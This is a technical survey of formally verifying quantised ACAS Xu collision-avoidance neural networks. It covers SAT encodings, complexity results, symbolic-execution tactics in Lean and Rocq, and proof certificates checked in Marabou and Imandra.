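The sum bit takes eight clauses, one for each combination of the three incoming bits. The carry takes six, two for each of the three pairs of incoming bits. One makes the carry 1 if both bits are 1, and the other makes it 0 if both are 0. A full adder therefore takes 14 clauses.

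An ACAS Xu network has 13,000 weights and performs one addition for each, if the bias counts as the starting value of each sum. With 32-bit sums, this gives

13,000 × 32 = 416,000 full adders,

416,000 × 14 = 5,824,000 clauses.

This does not include multiplication, but multiplying by a known weight takes only a few more additions. Since 37 = 32 + 4 + 1, 37x is the sum of three shifted copies of x, which takes two additions. Multiplying by 90 = 64 + 16 + 8 + 2 takes three. Rounding adds almost no work, because dividing by 128 and rounding down just drops the last seven bits.

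Henzinger and colleagues give 32 bits as the usual register width, but an eight-bit network needs fewer. By their general formula, a sum of n products of k-bit numbers fits in 2k + log₂(n) + 1 bits, so a sum of 50 products of eight-bit numbers fits in 23 bits. Using 23-bit registers would reduce the estimate to 299,000 full adders and about 4.2 million clauses.

SAT solvers can finish some formulas of this size quickly and fail on much smaller ones, so the number of clauses does not determine how long the solver will take. The five eight-bit inputs determine every other bit in the formula, so only 40 bits are free. But each input bit affects the scores through six layers of sums and long chains of carries, so the solver may have to fix many bits before it finds a contradiction.

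### What complexity theory says about the problem

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. It is in PSPACE if a computer can solve it with a moderate amount of memory, however long that takes. PSPACE contains all of NP, and most researchers believe it is larger. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class translates into it efficiently, and complete if it also belongs to the class.

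Deciding whether a real-valued ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete if linear inequalities describe the property, as they do for ACAS Xu. Katz and colleagues stated this in 2017, and Alsmann and colleagues credit the proof to a 2021 paper by two of them. An activation pattern serves as a short certificate that a counterexample exists, because a linear program can find the input once the pattern is known.

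Henzinger and colleagues proved that the corresponding problem for quantised networks is PSPACE-hard, and concluded that quantised networks are harder to verify than real-valued ones. But their theorem allows the network to use extremely large bit widths, and allows the property to be a bit-vector formula, which can combine individual output bits with "and", "or" and "not".

The proof turns a logical formula with "for all" and "there exists" into a verification problem. To represent every combination of k "for all" variables at once, the network uses numbers with 2ᵏ bits. For 30 such variables, each number has 1,073,741,824 bits. The construction still counts as efficient because the problem statement only has to contain the bit width, which in this case takes ten digits to write.

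Alsmann and colleagues separate these conditions. They distinguish networks that are already quantised from networks that come with exact fractions and a separate description of the number format in which to run them:

| What the verifier receives | Linear property | Bit-vector property |
|---|---|---|
| Network in exact arithmetic | NP-complete | – |
| Network that is already quantised | NP-complete | NP-complete |
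| Exact network and a fixed-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Exact network and a floating-point format with a constant exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Exact network and any floating-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard |

They attribute the increase from NP to PSPACE to the richer properties, not to quantisation. Their own table suggests that it takes both a bit-vector property and a number format given separately, since bit-vector properties alone do not make an already quantised network harder. (The linear results in the last three rows seem less secure than the others. The proof uses a limit on the size of solutions to linear programs, and it is not obvious that this limit applies to a network that rounds.)

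An ACAS Xu network with eight-bit weights is already quantised, and its properties are linear. Its verification problem therefore belongs to a family that is NP-complete, like the real-valued one, and the PSPACE result does not apply. The short proof is even simpler than for the real-valued problem, because it is the counterexample itself, which consists of five small integers.

Alsmann and colleagues conclude that sound tools for quantised networks are feasible "without any asymptotic overhead" compared with real-valued solvers. This is too optimistic as a practical forecast. One NP-complete problem can be translated into another with only polynomial growth in size, but that growth can still turn 13,000 multiplications into millions of clauses. The translation can also hide the linear structure that makes the specialised verifiers fast.

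Worst-case results cannot show how hard the 45 ACAS Xu networks are to verify. They describe how effort grows across an infinite family of networks, including ones designed to be difficult, while the benchmark is a finite set of trained networks with five inputs each. The real-valued problem is also NP-complete, yet nnenum needed only minutes per network for most of the benchmark. Experiments are a better guide to how hard the quantised networks are to verify.

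### How much better encodings help

Giacobbe and colleagues improved the encoding by changing the order of the additions. A program normally adds the products one after another, so the first of 50 products passes through 49 additions. Adding the products in pairs, then adding those sums in pairs, and so on, reduces this to at most six without changing the result.

On their digit network, the balanced encoding reduced the median time for a six-bit robustness check with the SMT solver Boolector from 3 hours 25 minutes to 18 minutes. With seven or more bits, the ordinary encoding never finished within 16 hours. The balanced encoding took a median of 3 hours 41 minutes at eight bits and almost nine hours at ten. Each extra bit roughly doubled the time on average.

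The choice of solver mattered just as much. Z3, CVC4 and Yices all failed on the six-bit network, even with the balanced encoding. Sena and colleagues found the opposite ranking, with Yices up to a hundred times as fast as Boolector, but the networks in that test had at most 14 hidden units. Results on such small networks evidently do not show which solver will work best on larger ones.

Henzinger and colleagues added three further techniques. Two of them rely on interval analysis, which bounds each unit before the solver starts. The unit from the worked example shows how they work:

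- **Removing dead branches.** If both inputs can be anything from 0 to 127, the sum lies between −11,418 and 4,711. After division and rounding, the result is at most 36, so the upper clamp can never apply and the encoding can leave it out. If the inputs are limited to 90–110 and 20–30, the result lies between 5 and 17, and neither clamp is necessary.
- **Using fewer bits.** Numbers between −11,418 and 4,711 fit in 15 bits, so the encoding does not need 32 for this sum.
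- **Sharing multiplications.** If one unit needs 3x and another needs 6x, the encoding can compute 3x once and shift it by one bit. Short weights often coincide. If eight-bit weights were spread evenly over their 256 values, the 50 weights leaving a hidden ACAS Xu unit would include about five matching pairs.

They tested the techniques on a six-bit digit network with the same layer sizes as Giacobbe's. The baseline was the balanced encoding in Boolector, with either of two SAT solvers, Lingeling or CaDiCaL:

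| Largest change per pixel | Baseline with Lingeling | Baseline with CaDiCaL | With the three techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 of 99 | 92 of 99 | 99 of 99 |
| 2 | 0 of 99 | 20 of 99 | 94 of 99 |
| 3 | 0 of 96 | 2 of 96 | 71 of 96 |
| 4 | 0 of 97 | 1 of 97 | 54 of 97 |

The median time fell from 2,798 seconds with CaDiCaL to 5 seconds with the new method. This understates the improvement, because each median covers only the cases its method finished, and the new method finished many harder ones. On a similar set of clothing images, the new method also solved far more cases than the baseline, but only 18 of 44 at the largest change.

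Henzinger and colleagues then switched off one part at a time:

| Version | Cases solved of 391 | Total time for solved cases |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on | 318 | 7.9 hours |
| Without shared multiplications | 316 | 7.7 hours |
| Without reduced bit widths | 315 | 5.1 hours |
| Without interval analysis | 107 | 126.0 hours |
| Without dead-branch removal | 88 | 83.2 hours |

Almost all of the improvement comes from removing dead branches. The other two techniques may do harm on their own, since the version without dead-branch removal solved fewer cases than the CaDiCaL baseline, which solved 115. Boolector first tries a fast local search and bit-blasts the formula only if that fails. Henzinger and colleagues suggest that the two techniques may hinder this search by creating extra links between variables.

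Sena and colleagues also found that adding ranges from interval analysis, computed by the program analyser Frama-C, made some checks up to a hundred times as fast, but only for properties that were true. When a counterexample existed, the solver found it about as quickly without the ranges.

These experiments do not show directly how the techniques would perform on ACAS Xu. Henzinger's digit network has 52,650 parameters, about four times as many as an ACAS Xu network, so the number of multiplications alone is not prohibitive. But the digit network has only 96 hidden units in two layers, while an ACAS Xu network has 300 in six, and each input pixel could change by at most 4. Property 1 leaves both angles free. Interval ranges widen from layer to layer, so over such a large region they would probably leave most of the later units undecided, and few branches would be dead.

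## How far does a general symbolic-execution tactic get on the quantised networks?

Nobody appears to have published results from running a symbolic-execution tactic on a quantised ACAS Xu network, so any estimate of how far one would get has to be based on the size of the networks and the speed of similar tools on other programs. The closest measurement comes from Sena and colleagues, who proved property 1 on all 45 networks in fixed-point arithmetic. They used an ordinary program verifier, without a proof assistant, and a very coarse number format.

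A tactic is a command in a proof assistant that builds part of a proof automatically. A symbolic-execution tactic runs a program on unknown inputs, like any symbolic execution engine, but it also has to prove that each step follows from the formal definition of the programming language. The proof assistant's kernel then checks the proof, so a bug in the tactic can make a proof fail but cannot make a false property pass.

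This protection matters in practice. *Enhancing Symbolic Execution with Machine-Checked Safety Proofs* (Trabish and Itzhaky, 2026) extends the symbolic execution engine KLEE to write a proof for the proof assistant Rocq as it runs. During this work, Trabish and Itzhaky found that KLEE failed to check for the overflow caused by dividing −2,147,483,648 by −1 in 32-bit arithmetic. KLEE explored every path of a short program containing such a division and reported no errors.

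### One step of the tactic

The quantised unit from the earlier example, with weights 37 and −90 and a bias of 12, looks like this as a program:

```
s = 12
s = s + 37 * x1
s = s - 90 * x2
r = s >> 7
if r < 0 then y = 0
else if r > 127 then y = 127
else y = r
```

The shift in the fourth line divides by 128 and rounds down. At every point, the tactic has a goal, which is the claim that still needs a proof. Here, the goal is that the rest of the program, started from the current state, produces an output that meets the property. For the second line, the tactic does the following:

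1. It matches the line with the language's rule for assignments. According to this rule, a goal about "v = e" and the code after it follows from a goal about only the code after it, in a state where v has the value of e.
2. It rewrites the state. The current value of s is 12, so the new value is 12 + 37x₁.
3. It simplifies the result, for example by adding up constants or removing values that the program has overwritten.
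4. It builds a proof term, which shows the kernel how the old goal follows from the new one.

An ordinary engine does only the first three, as quick changes to its own data. The proof term adds work to even trivial simplifications. For example, KLEE always writes constants first, so it turns α + 1 into 1 + α. The kernel accepts this change only with a proof, so Trabish and Itzhaky defined KLEE's simplifications again in Rocq and proved that they never change an expression's value.

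After the third line, s is 12 + 37x₁ − 90x₂, and after the fourth, r is that sum divided by 128 and rounded down. At the if-statement, the tactic has to fork or merge. Once it has processed every line of the network, only a statement about integers is left to prove.

The difficulty of symbolic execution comes from the number of steps, the growth of the state, the branches, and the arithmetic in the final goal. A tactic that handles three of these well can still fail on the fourth.

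### Thirteen thousand steps

If each weight takes one step, a single pass through an ACAS Xu network takes 13,000 steps, plus the rounding and clamping for 300 units. If each step takes 10 milliseconds, the pass takes 130 seconds, which is slow but bearable.

Now suppose instead that step k takes k × 0.1 milliseconds, because the tactic has more to carry with each step. The total is

0.1 ms × (1 + 2 + … + 13,000) ≈ 8,450 seconds,

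or about 2.3 hours, for one path. Small tests would not reveal the problem. On any program with fewer than about 200 steps, the tactic that slows down finishes before the one with the constant rate.

Both rates are assumptions, but the measurements by Trabish and Itzhaky suggest that 10 milliseconds is realistic. These are some of their results, with the time per instruction worked out from them:

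| Program | Instructions | Paths | KLEE's analysis | Rocq's proof check | Check per instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiSE_gcd | 29,228 | 1,507 | 120 s | 250 s | 9 ms |
| svcomp_modulus | 15,082 | 398 | 291 s | 563 s | 37 ms |
| svcomp_num2 | 11,744 | 256 | 1.3 s | 102 s | 9 ms |
| is_prime | 2,553 | 30 | 1.3 s | 16 s | 6 ms |
| fnv1a | 18 | 2 | 2,049 s | 0.9 s | 50 ms |

The last rate is high because even the shortest proofs take about a second to check. For all programs with more than 1,000 instructions, the rate was between 6 and 37 milliseconds per instruction. Each weight needs at least one multiplication and one addition, so a network has at least 26,000 instructions. At these rates, checking the proof for one path would take about 3 to 16 minutes.

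WiSE_gcd had more instructions than this, so Rocq can check proofs of this length. But its 29,228 instructions were spread over 1,507 paths, or about 19 per path, whereas a network has 26,000 on every path. The state can grow more along a longer path. The prototype also doesn't support arrays or pointers yet, so someone would have to write every weight and intermediate value as a separate constant or variable.

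The tactic that slows down is also realistic. In a 2026 talk, the developers of Lean, another proof assistant, said that verification-condition generation had not scaled in proof assistants so far. A verification-condition generator turns a program and its specification into a list of logical claims that together imply the program is correct, and a symbolic-execution tactic is one way to do this. The developers credited Adam Chlipala's research group with documenting the problem for Rocq, and described the same problem in Lean.

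Andres Erbsen, who works on software verification at Google, reduced the problem to a tiny challenge. The program reads a number b, copies it to a, and then repeats two lines n times:

```
a = a + a
a = a - b
```

The first line doubles a and the second undoes the doubling, so a always ends up equal to the input. Proving this only requires going through the lines. But with MetaM, the framework in which Lean's tactics normally run, the time grows faster than n.

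The Lean developers responded with SymM, a new framework for symbolic execution, and released its core in Lean 4.28.0 in February (Lean, 2026). In the talk, SymM's running time on Erbsen's challenge grows in proportion to n, up to n = 1,000. De Moura (2026) reports in *sym interactive mode* that SymM processes more than 4,000 program steps in under a second on benchmarks Erbsen proposed. At that rate, 13,000 steps would take about three seconds instead of 130.

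Moving to SymM also sped up Velvet, a full program verifier built in Lean. Velvet used to be about three times slower than Dafny, an established verifier that relies on a large amount of unverified code. With SymM, it was faster than Dafny on 24 of 27 benchmarks and competitive on the other three. The developers call these results preliminary, and the benchmarks are ordinary programs, but the results suggest that proof assistants are not inherently slow at this task.

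### Keeping the state small

The talk works through Erbsen's challenge for n = 1 and shows how a simple tactic slows down. The tactic records the state as a list of updates: b is v, a is v, a is v + v, a is v. The overwritten values of a stay in the list until a final simplification removes them. For n repetitions, the list grows to 2n + 2 entries. If every step has to search the earlier updates, step k takes time proportional to k, as in the 2.3-hour estimate.

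A tactic can avoid the challenge's difficulty by immediately removing overwritten values and simplifying v + v − v to v, which keeps its state to at most two entries. SymM's linear time on this program therefore doesn't guarantee linear time on a neural network, where little cancels. To work through a layer, the tactic needs all 50 values from the previous layer, each a different expression. Rounding prevents the tactic from combining these expressions into short formulas in the five inputs.

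The tactic has to store each value once and refer to it by name, because otherwise the formula would contain trillions of multiplications. Preserving shared terms is one of the Lean developers' three main recommendations, along with applying rules efficiently and reusing the simplifier's stored results from one step to the next.

SymM gains much of its speed by giving up some flexibility. An ordinary Lean tactic can remove assumptions or move them back into the goal, and the system has to keep track of these changes. SymM doesn't allow either change. According to Lean's documentation, this restriction reduces the time for key operations from O(n log n) to O(1), so they take the same time however large the problem is. A talk abstract from the Beneficial AI Foundation adds that SymM can also check quickly whether two expressions are equal, because its list of assumptions can only grow. The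 check looks mainly at how the expressions are written, so it misses some equalities that Lean's usual check would find with more computation.

Measurements from other tools support the emphasis on small states. Trabish and Itzhaky first used general-purpose Rocq tactics to prove each instruction correct, and a typical proof term was 53,000 bytes. They then proved one general lemma for each kind of instruction and applied it wherever that kind appeared, which reduced the term to about 700 bytes. They also named every repeated expression, so Rocq checked it only once. Together, these changes made proof checking 4.8 times as fast on average.

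Without the named expressions, the files for the two longest proofs, WiSE_gcd and svcomp_modulus, grew to about 2 GB and 23 GB, and Rocq ran out of memory on both. With them, it finished in a few minutes.

Simplification was just as important for Sena and colleagues, whose verifier doesn't build proofs. When they switched simplification off, every check in their tests on small networks used up the machine's 128 GB of memory.

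### Forking and merging with proofs

A tactic that forks at every if-statement has to prove the property separately on every path. The 484,555 paths that nnenum followed for property 2 on the real-valued N₄,₂ would take two years at 130 seconds per path, and over two weeks at three seconds.

These figures are too high because paths share their early steps, which the tactic processes only once. Two other factors would raise them: the upper clamp adds a third case to each unit, and the tactic has to prove that the branches it drops are infeasible. Interval analysis shows that the example unit never reaches its upper clamp. A tactic without interval analysis needs a solver to prove this, and may have to repeat the proof for the same unit on thousands of paths.

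Checking branches early does not always save time. Sena and colleagues called the solver during symbolic execution to rule out infeasible branches, but this did not make verification faster. They suggest that the many calls took more time than they saved. Böing and colleagues found that early checks did save time when they listed every path separately, because one check could rule out many paths. The difference makes sense because Sena's verifier normally merges the branches into one formula, so early checks have far fewer paths to rule out.

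Merging leaves the tactic with a single pass but gives the simplifier more work. The usual way to simplify "if c then x else y" is to assume c while simplifying x and not c while simplifying y. Stored results may not be valid under the new assumption, so the simplifier starts again inside each branch. According to Lean's documentation, the work can then grow as 2ⁿ for n nested conditionals. In an ACAS Xu network, the sum inside each ReLU depends on 50 ReLUs from the previous layer, so starting again each time would undo most of the benefit of sharing.

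SymM's simplifier avoids this by not assuming the condition. This loses very little for a ReLU, because in "if s > 0 then s else 0", knowing that s is positive doesn't make s any simpler. But even with merging, proving the final goal still requires ruling out combinations of active and inactive units.

### The final arithmetic goal

After a merged run, the remaining goal is to show that for all five integer inputs within the property's ranges, the scores meet the required condition. Lean's tactic for such goals is bv_decide, which works on fixed-width integers. The Lean documentation describes how it proceeds:

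1. It assumes that the goal is false and looks for a contradiction.
2. It simplifies all the assumptions and combines them into one expression.
3. It bit-blasts this expression, which turns it into a circuit made of "and" and "not" gates. A proof in Lean guarantees that the translation is correct.
4. It converts the circuit into a list of clauses.
5. It runs the SAT solver CaDiCaL on the clauses. If CaDiCaL finds a solution, the goal is false and bv_decide presents the solution as a counterexample.
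6. If there is no solution, CaDiCaL returns a certificate in a format called LRAT. A checker, itself proved correct in Lean, confirms the certificate, and bv_decide completes the proof.

CaDiCaL can therefore make mistakes without endangering the result. Users can also save the certificate in a file so that others can check the proof without running the solver. For speed, however, bv_decide compiles the checker into an ordinary program and accepts its answer as an axiom, so anyone who relies on the proof has to trust Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. Trabish and Itzhaky leave a larger gap in their proofs, which accept every answer from the SMT solver as an axiom without a certificate. They note that existing tools could close this gap.

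For a whole ACAS Xu network with 32-bit sums, the additions alone produce about 5.8 million clauses. By default, bv_decide limits CaDiCaL to ten seconds. Users would probably have to raise this limit a great deal, since CaDiCaL often took far longer on the digit network of Henzinger and colleagues.

That network differs from the ACAS Xu networks, which have only five inputs, so its times do not apply directly to them. But interval analysis was the main reason those checks became much faster, and none of bv_decide's documented steps does the same for a network. Calling bv_decide directly on a whole network would therefore probably fail for a large region, such as that of property 1, though it might succeed for a very small one.

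A program's length is a poor guide to how difficult its arithmetic is. KLEE took 34 minutes to analyse the hash function fnv1a, mostly because of the solver, although the program had only 18 instructions and two paths. Rocq then checked the proof in under a second because the proof assumed that the solver's answers were correct. Unlike neural networks, hash functions are designed to scramble their inputs, so this result is a reason for caution about ACAS Xu but does not predict how long its networks would take to analyse.

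A forking tactic could avoid bit-blasting, since each path through a quantised network gives an integer linear program. Lean's general-purpose tactic grind includes a solver for linear integer arithmetic that accepts such goals. But each goal may still be hard, and there could be hundreds of thousands of them.

### General program verifiers on network code

Sena and colleagues used ESBMC, a model checker for C programs. It runs the program symbolically, turns the result into a single formula and passes the formula to an SMT solver. Before each run, Frama-C added a range for every intermediate value. On ACAS Xu, they compared ESBMC with Marabou and Neurify (a successor to ReluVal), two specialised verifiers that treat the networks as real-valued.

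| Tool | Arithmetic | Property 1 proved |
|---|---|---|
| ESBMC | 32-bit fixed point | 45 of 45 |
| Neurify | real-valued | 45 of 45 |
| Marabou | real-valued | 32 of 45, no answer on 13 |

ESBMC was considerably faster than Marabou. Neurify was faster than ESBMC on most networks when it could use up to 22 processors, but with one processor it was slower on 24 of the 45.

The number format makes this apparent success for general methods less impressive, even though the same networks trouble a proof-assistant tactic. Only four of the 32 bits hold the fraction, and the other 28 hold the sign and the whole-number part. Every value in the network is therefore a multiple of 1/16, and a weight of 0.03 becomes zero.

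The format may also have left very few inputs to check. In scaled units, property 1 allows distances from 0.6 to 0.6799, and the only multiple of 1/16 in that range is 0.625. Each of the two speeds has only one possible value, and each of the two angles has 17, so the region contains 17 × 17 = 289 inputs. This assumes that the program reads scaled inputs in the same format as the rest of the network. If it also rounds the limits of the region outwards, there could be a few thousand inputs. Either way, a computer could run the network on all of them in moments.

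The result still shows that a general verifier can turn all 13,000 multiplications into a formula and solve it, but not that it could handle a finer format, in which the region has many more inputs. ESBMC's times were almost the same for all 45 networks. Sena and colleagues attribute this to its efficient formulas, but it might also be because the region contains very few inputs.

In their tests on small networks, constant propagation, which computes in advance everything that doesn't depend on the input, made no difference because every input could vary. Slicing, which removes code that cannot affect the property, helped only a little, probably because almost every unit affects the output. The order of the additions hardly mattered, since ESBMC rearranges them itself. More bits made the checks slower up to about 15 bits, but there was no clear trend from 16 upwards. Giacobbe and colleagues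 had found that each extra bit roughly doubled the time, but their network was much larger and their results covered only six to ten bits, so the two findings do not necessarily conflict.

VerQ2, the tool Downing, Eiers and colleagues describe in *Quantitative Symbolic Robustness Verification for Quantized Neural Networks*, forks into up to three branches at each unit: below the lower limit, above the upper limit, and in between. It represents each rounded value by a new whole number and uses Z3 to check whether a path is feasible. At the end of each path, it counts the inputs that the network misclassifies.

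A count of misclassified inputs is more informative than a yes-or-no robustness result. In one example, two networks for detecting Parkinson's disease from voice recordings both failed a robustness check over 1,089 possible inputs, but one misclassified 12 of them and the other 273.

The main test used 16 networks for the same task, with eight-bit values, 22 inputs and at most 70 hidden units. In each of 160 checks, 11 inputs could vary, which gave regions of around three billion possible inputs. VerQ2 had half an hour per check:

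| Result | Checks | Average time | Estimated time to try every input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact count, no misclassified inputs | 114 | 56 seconds | 22 hours |
| Exact count, some misclassified inputs | 5 | 74 seconds | 25 hours |
| Only an upper limit on robustness | 41 | 18 minutes | 25 hours |

Forking can therefore work on quantised networks, even with billions of possible inputs. But about a quarter of the checks did not finish, though the networks had less than a quarter of ACAS Xu's 300 hidden units. Part of the difficulty comes from counting misclassified inputs, since a tool that only needs a yes or no can stop at the first one.

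Downing and colleagues also tried to reduce the number of calls to Z3. VerQ2 tracks whether each value is positive, negative or zero, which is sometimes enough to decide a branch. Like nnenum, it also carries an example input along each path, which can show that a branch is feasible without calling Z3. Together, these made the Parkinson's checks 1.43 times as fast on average, and checks on a breast cancer network 1.13 times as fast. Signs alone cannot decide the unit with weights 37 and −90, because one product is positive and the other negative. Tracking the full range of each value would immediately rule out the unit's upper clamp.

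For floating-point code, the best evidence is still the test by Manino and colleagues, in which software verifiers solved few programs from an expanded version of the group's benchmark, NeuroCodeBench. Manino and colleagues report that the benchmark has since led to far fewer wrong answers from most tools, but conclude that existing tools cannot yet cope with the scale of the problem. They recommend giving software verifiers procedures made specifically for neural network code, and plan to adapt linear bounds and branch-and-bound from the specialised tools to floating-point arithmetic.

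## Can a proof assistant check work done by a specialised verifier?

Lean's bv_decide leaves the search to an external SAT solver and then checks the solver's certificate. The same approach works for neural networks. A specialised verifier does the search, using heuristics and floating-point shortcuts, and a small checker, proved correct in a proof assistant, checks the result. A bug in the verifier therefore cannot make a false property pass.

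If a property is false, a counterexample serves as the certificate. A certificate for a true property must show that no input in the region is a counterexample, and no known type of certificate stays short in every case. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) notes that finding one would prove NP = coNP, which most researchers expect to be false. In practice, a certificate's length depends mostly on how often the verifier had to split the problem into cases.

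### A certificate worked by hand

When a list of linear inequalities has no solution, Farkas' lemma guarantees that each inequality can be multiplied by a number so that the results add up to 0 ≤ −1. These multipliers are a short certificate that no solution exists. None of them can be negative, because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it.

Take the toy network again, with a and b between 0 and 1. Its two units output r = ReLU(a − b) and s = ReLU(b − a), and y = r + s. The query asks for an input with y ≥ 1.1. In the case where the first unit is active and the second is inactive, six facts contradict one another:

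| Fact | As an inequality | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| The query requires y ≥ 1.1 | −y ≤ −1.1 | 10 |
| y is the sum of r and s | y − r − s ≤ 0 | 10 |
| The first unit is active | r − a + b ≤ 0 | 10 |
| The second unit is inactive | s ≤ 0 | 10 |
| a is at most 1 | a ≤ 1 | 10 |
| b is at least 0 | −b ≤ 0 | 10 |

Multiplying and adding the six lines cancels every variable on the left and leaves −11 + 10 = −1 on the right. The result, 0 ≤ −1, is false, so no such input exists.

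The multipliers are all equal because every weight is 1 or −1. If the first unit computed 2a − 3b and the query asked for y ≥ 2.1, the last two multipliers would be 20 and 30. Finding the multipliers takes a solver, but the simplex method produces them as a by-product when it shows that a linear program has no solution. Checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

### A tree with a certificate at each leaf

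The table covers one combination of unit states. A complete proof is a tree that mirrors the verifier's search:

```
Is the first unit active?
├─ no:  r = 0, s ≤ 1                 certificate
└─ yes: Is the second unit active?
        ├─ no:  r = a − b, s = 0         certificate (the table above)
        └─ yes: r = a − b, s = b − a     certificate
```

In the top leaf, the second unit's starting range is enough, because y cannot exceed 0 + 1. In the bottom leaf, r and s cancel and y is 0. The checker must confirm that the branches at each split cover every possibility and that the multipliers at each leaf give a contradiction. It needs no information about why the verifier chose these splits.

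A lemma can replace the second split. If the first unit is active, then a − b ≥ 0, so the second unit's sum b − a is at most 0. This bound follows from linear facts, so it has a Farkas certificate. The next step, that the second unit's output s is 0, uses the ReLU and is not linear, so the proof cites a rule ("if the sum is at most 0, the output is 0") from a fixed list built into the checker. The tree now has two leaves and one lemma.

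### Certificates for the ACAS Xu networks

Isac and colleagues added this kind of proof to Marabou, Reluplex's successor. A single run can tighten bounds many thousands of times, and storing a separate proof for each change would take too much memory. Marabou instead keeps two lists of multipliers for each variable, one that justifies its current lower bound and one for its upper bound, and updates them as the bounds change. The lists always refer to the bounds at the last split, so they do not grow with the number of changes.

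The experiment covered four properties on each of the 45 networks. Marabou found no counterexample for 113 of the 180 queries, and the proofs for these had over 1.46 million leaves. The checker accepted 97 of the 113 proofs in full and rejected 77 leaves in the rest, 55 of them in a single query. The SMT solver cvc5, which does not make rounding errors, then checked each rejected leaf in under 20 seconds and confirmed Marabou's answers. The checker had rejected these leaves because some of the multipliers in Marabou's proofs were not accurate enough. A slow, exact solver can therefore repair a fast verifier's proof when the verifier has already broken the difficult parts into small pieces.

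Producing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them took about a third as long as solving the queries. The experiment disabled several of Marabou's bound-tightening methods because they could not yet produce proofs, so the 5.7% probably leaves out the time lost by disabling them. Marabou also simplifies each query before the proof begins, and the proof check would not catch a mistake made at that stage.

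Memory became the main obstacle. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), Isac, Refaeli and colleagues ran a newer version of Marabou with a limit of 16 GB and five hours per query, and it ran out of memory on 57 of 180 queries. An average proof had 302,021 lists of multipliers. An ACAS Xu query has up to 605 equations (one for each of the 305 weighted sums and 300 ReLUs), so storing every list in full at eight bytes per number would take about 1.5 GB. Many of the multipliers are zero, which reduces the memory needed.

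Most of the lists belonged to lemmas that the proof never used. The new method removes these lemmas by working backwards from a contradiction. It looks up which bounds the contradiction depends on, which lemmas supplied those bounds, and which earlier lemmas those needed in turn, and it can then delete the rest.

An optional further step uses the slack in each contradiction to find unnecessary lemmas. Suppose the right-hand side is −2, and one lemma contributed −1 of this by lowering a bound from 1 to 0. With the original bound, the right-hand side would be −1, which is still a contradiction, so the proof does not need the lemma.

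| | Original | Unused lemmas removed | Slack used as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of multipliers per proof | 302,021 | 59,231 | 52,890 |
| Time to check a proof | 66.4 s | 8.7 s | 7.8 s |
| Time to solve a query | 266 s | 300 s | 295 s |
| Properties proved | 82 | 107 | 104 |
| Counterexamples found | 41 | 44 | 44 |
| Out of memory | 57 | 0 | 11 |
| Out of time | 0 | 29 | 21 |

The first three rows are averages over the queries that every version solved. Checking is faster partly because of better data structures, which alone cut the time from 66.4 to 46.6 seconds. The simpler method settled the most queries, although its proofs were slightly longer. It never ran out of memory, but it ran out of time on 29 queries, so the search is again the limiting factor.

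### A checker that has its own proof

Marabou's checker is an ordinary C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, so a bug or a rounding error could still make it accept a bad certificate. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, by Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, describes a replacement written in Imandra, a proof assistant in which users can both run programs and prove properties of them. The new checker uses exact arithmetic.

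The main theorem states that if the checker accepts a tree, the query at its root has no solution. The proof is by induction on the tree. At a leaf, it uses only the easy direction of Farkas' lemma, which says that if the multipliers give a contradiction, there is no solution. The hard direction, that such multipliers exist whenever there is no solution, determines whether a verifier can find a certificate, but doesn't affect whether the checker is right to accept one. At a split, the proof shows that any solution of the parent query also solves the query in one of the two branches.

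The theorem covers the query that Marabou passes to the checker, which consists of equations, bounds and a list of ReLUs. It does not cover whether that query matches the network file and the intended property. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) points out that neither ONNX nor VNN-LIB had a formally defined meaning, so there was no precise definition against which to prove the translation correct. The risk of a mismatch is probably small for the ACAS Xu networks, which use only matrix multiplication, addition and ReLU.

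Desmartin and colleagues did not test the checker on ACAS Xu. They used a network with 137 ReLUs that predicts vehicle collisions and a robot controller with 32, and kept only proofs smaller than 5 MB:

| | Proofs | Marabou's search | Marabou's own check | Imandra's check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle collisions | 276 | 5.40 s | 0.003 s | 24.64 s |
| Robot controller | 180 | 5.62 s | 0.03 s | 26.72 s |

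Both checkers accepted every proof. Imandra took nearly five times as long as the original search, and about 900 to 8,000 times as long as Marabou's own checker. If the same ratios held for ACAS Xu, an average minimised proof, which takes Marabou's checker 7.8 seconds, would take Imandra between 2 and 18 hours. The true ratio may be lower, since fixed overhead takes up a larger share of the time when a check lasts only milliseconds. Desmartin and colleagues suggest that their program could run much faster with better data structures, because it stores the multipliers as plain lists even when most of them are zero.

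The other gap is the lack of proved rules for ReLU lemmas, which a practical checker for these networks would need. The experiments switched off these lemmas in Marabou, so every proof consisted of splits and leaves. On ACAS Xu, minimisation removed more than 80% of the multiplier lists by deleting lemmas alone, so Marabou evidently uses lemmas heavily during its search.

### Prove a function once, then run it

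The Imandra checker is an example of proof by reflection. In this approach, someone writes a function inside the proof assistant and proves a general theorem about what its output means. Each later proof consists of running the function and applying the theorem to the result, whereas a symbolic-execution tactic has to build a new piece of proof for every instruction.

Bound propagation is well suited to this. Let B be a function that takes a network N and a box of inputs, and returns a range for each score. The theorem about B is:

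for every network N, every box and every x in the box, N(x) lies in B(N, box).

A proof that interval bounds are correct needs to cover each kind of step only once. For a weighted sum such as 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.5, with x₁ from 0 to 1 and x₂ from −1 to 2, the upper bound uses the largest x₁ and the smallest x₂, because x₂ has a negative weight. This gives 3 + 2 + 0.5 = 5.5, and the opposite choices give a lower bound of 0 − 4 + 0.5 = −3.5. A ReLU replaces any negative end of a range with zero. Induction on the layers then extends the result to networks of any size.

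Running B on one ACAS Xu network and one box takes 26,000 multiplications, two for each weight, but does not make the proof longer. Lean can run B inside its kernel, which is slow, or compile it first and rely on the compiler, as bv_decide does with its certificate checker.

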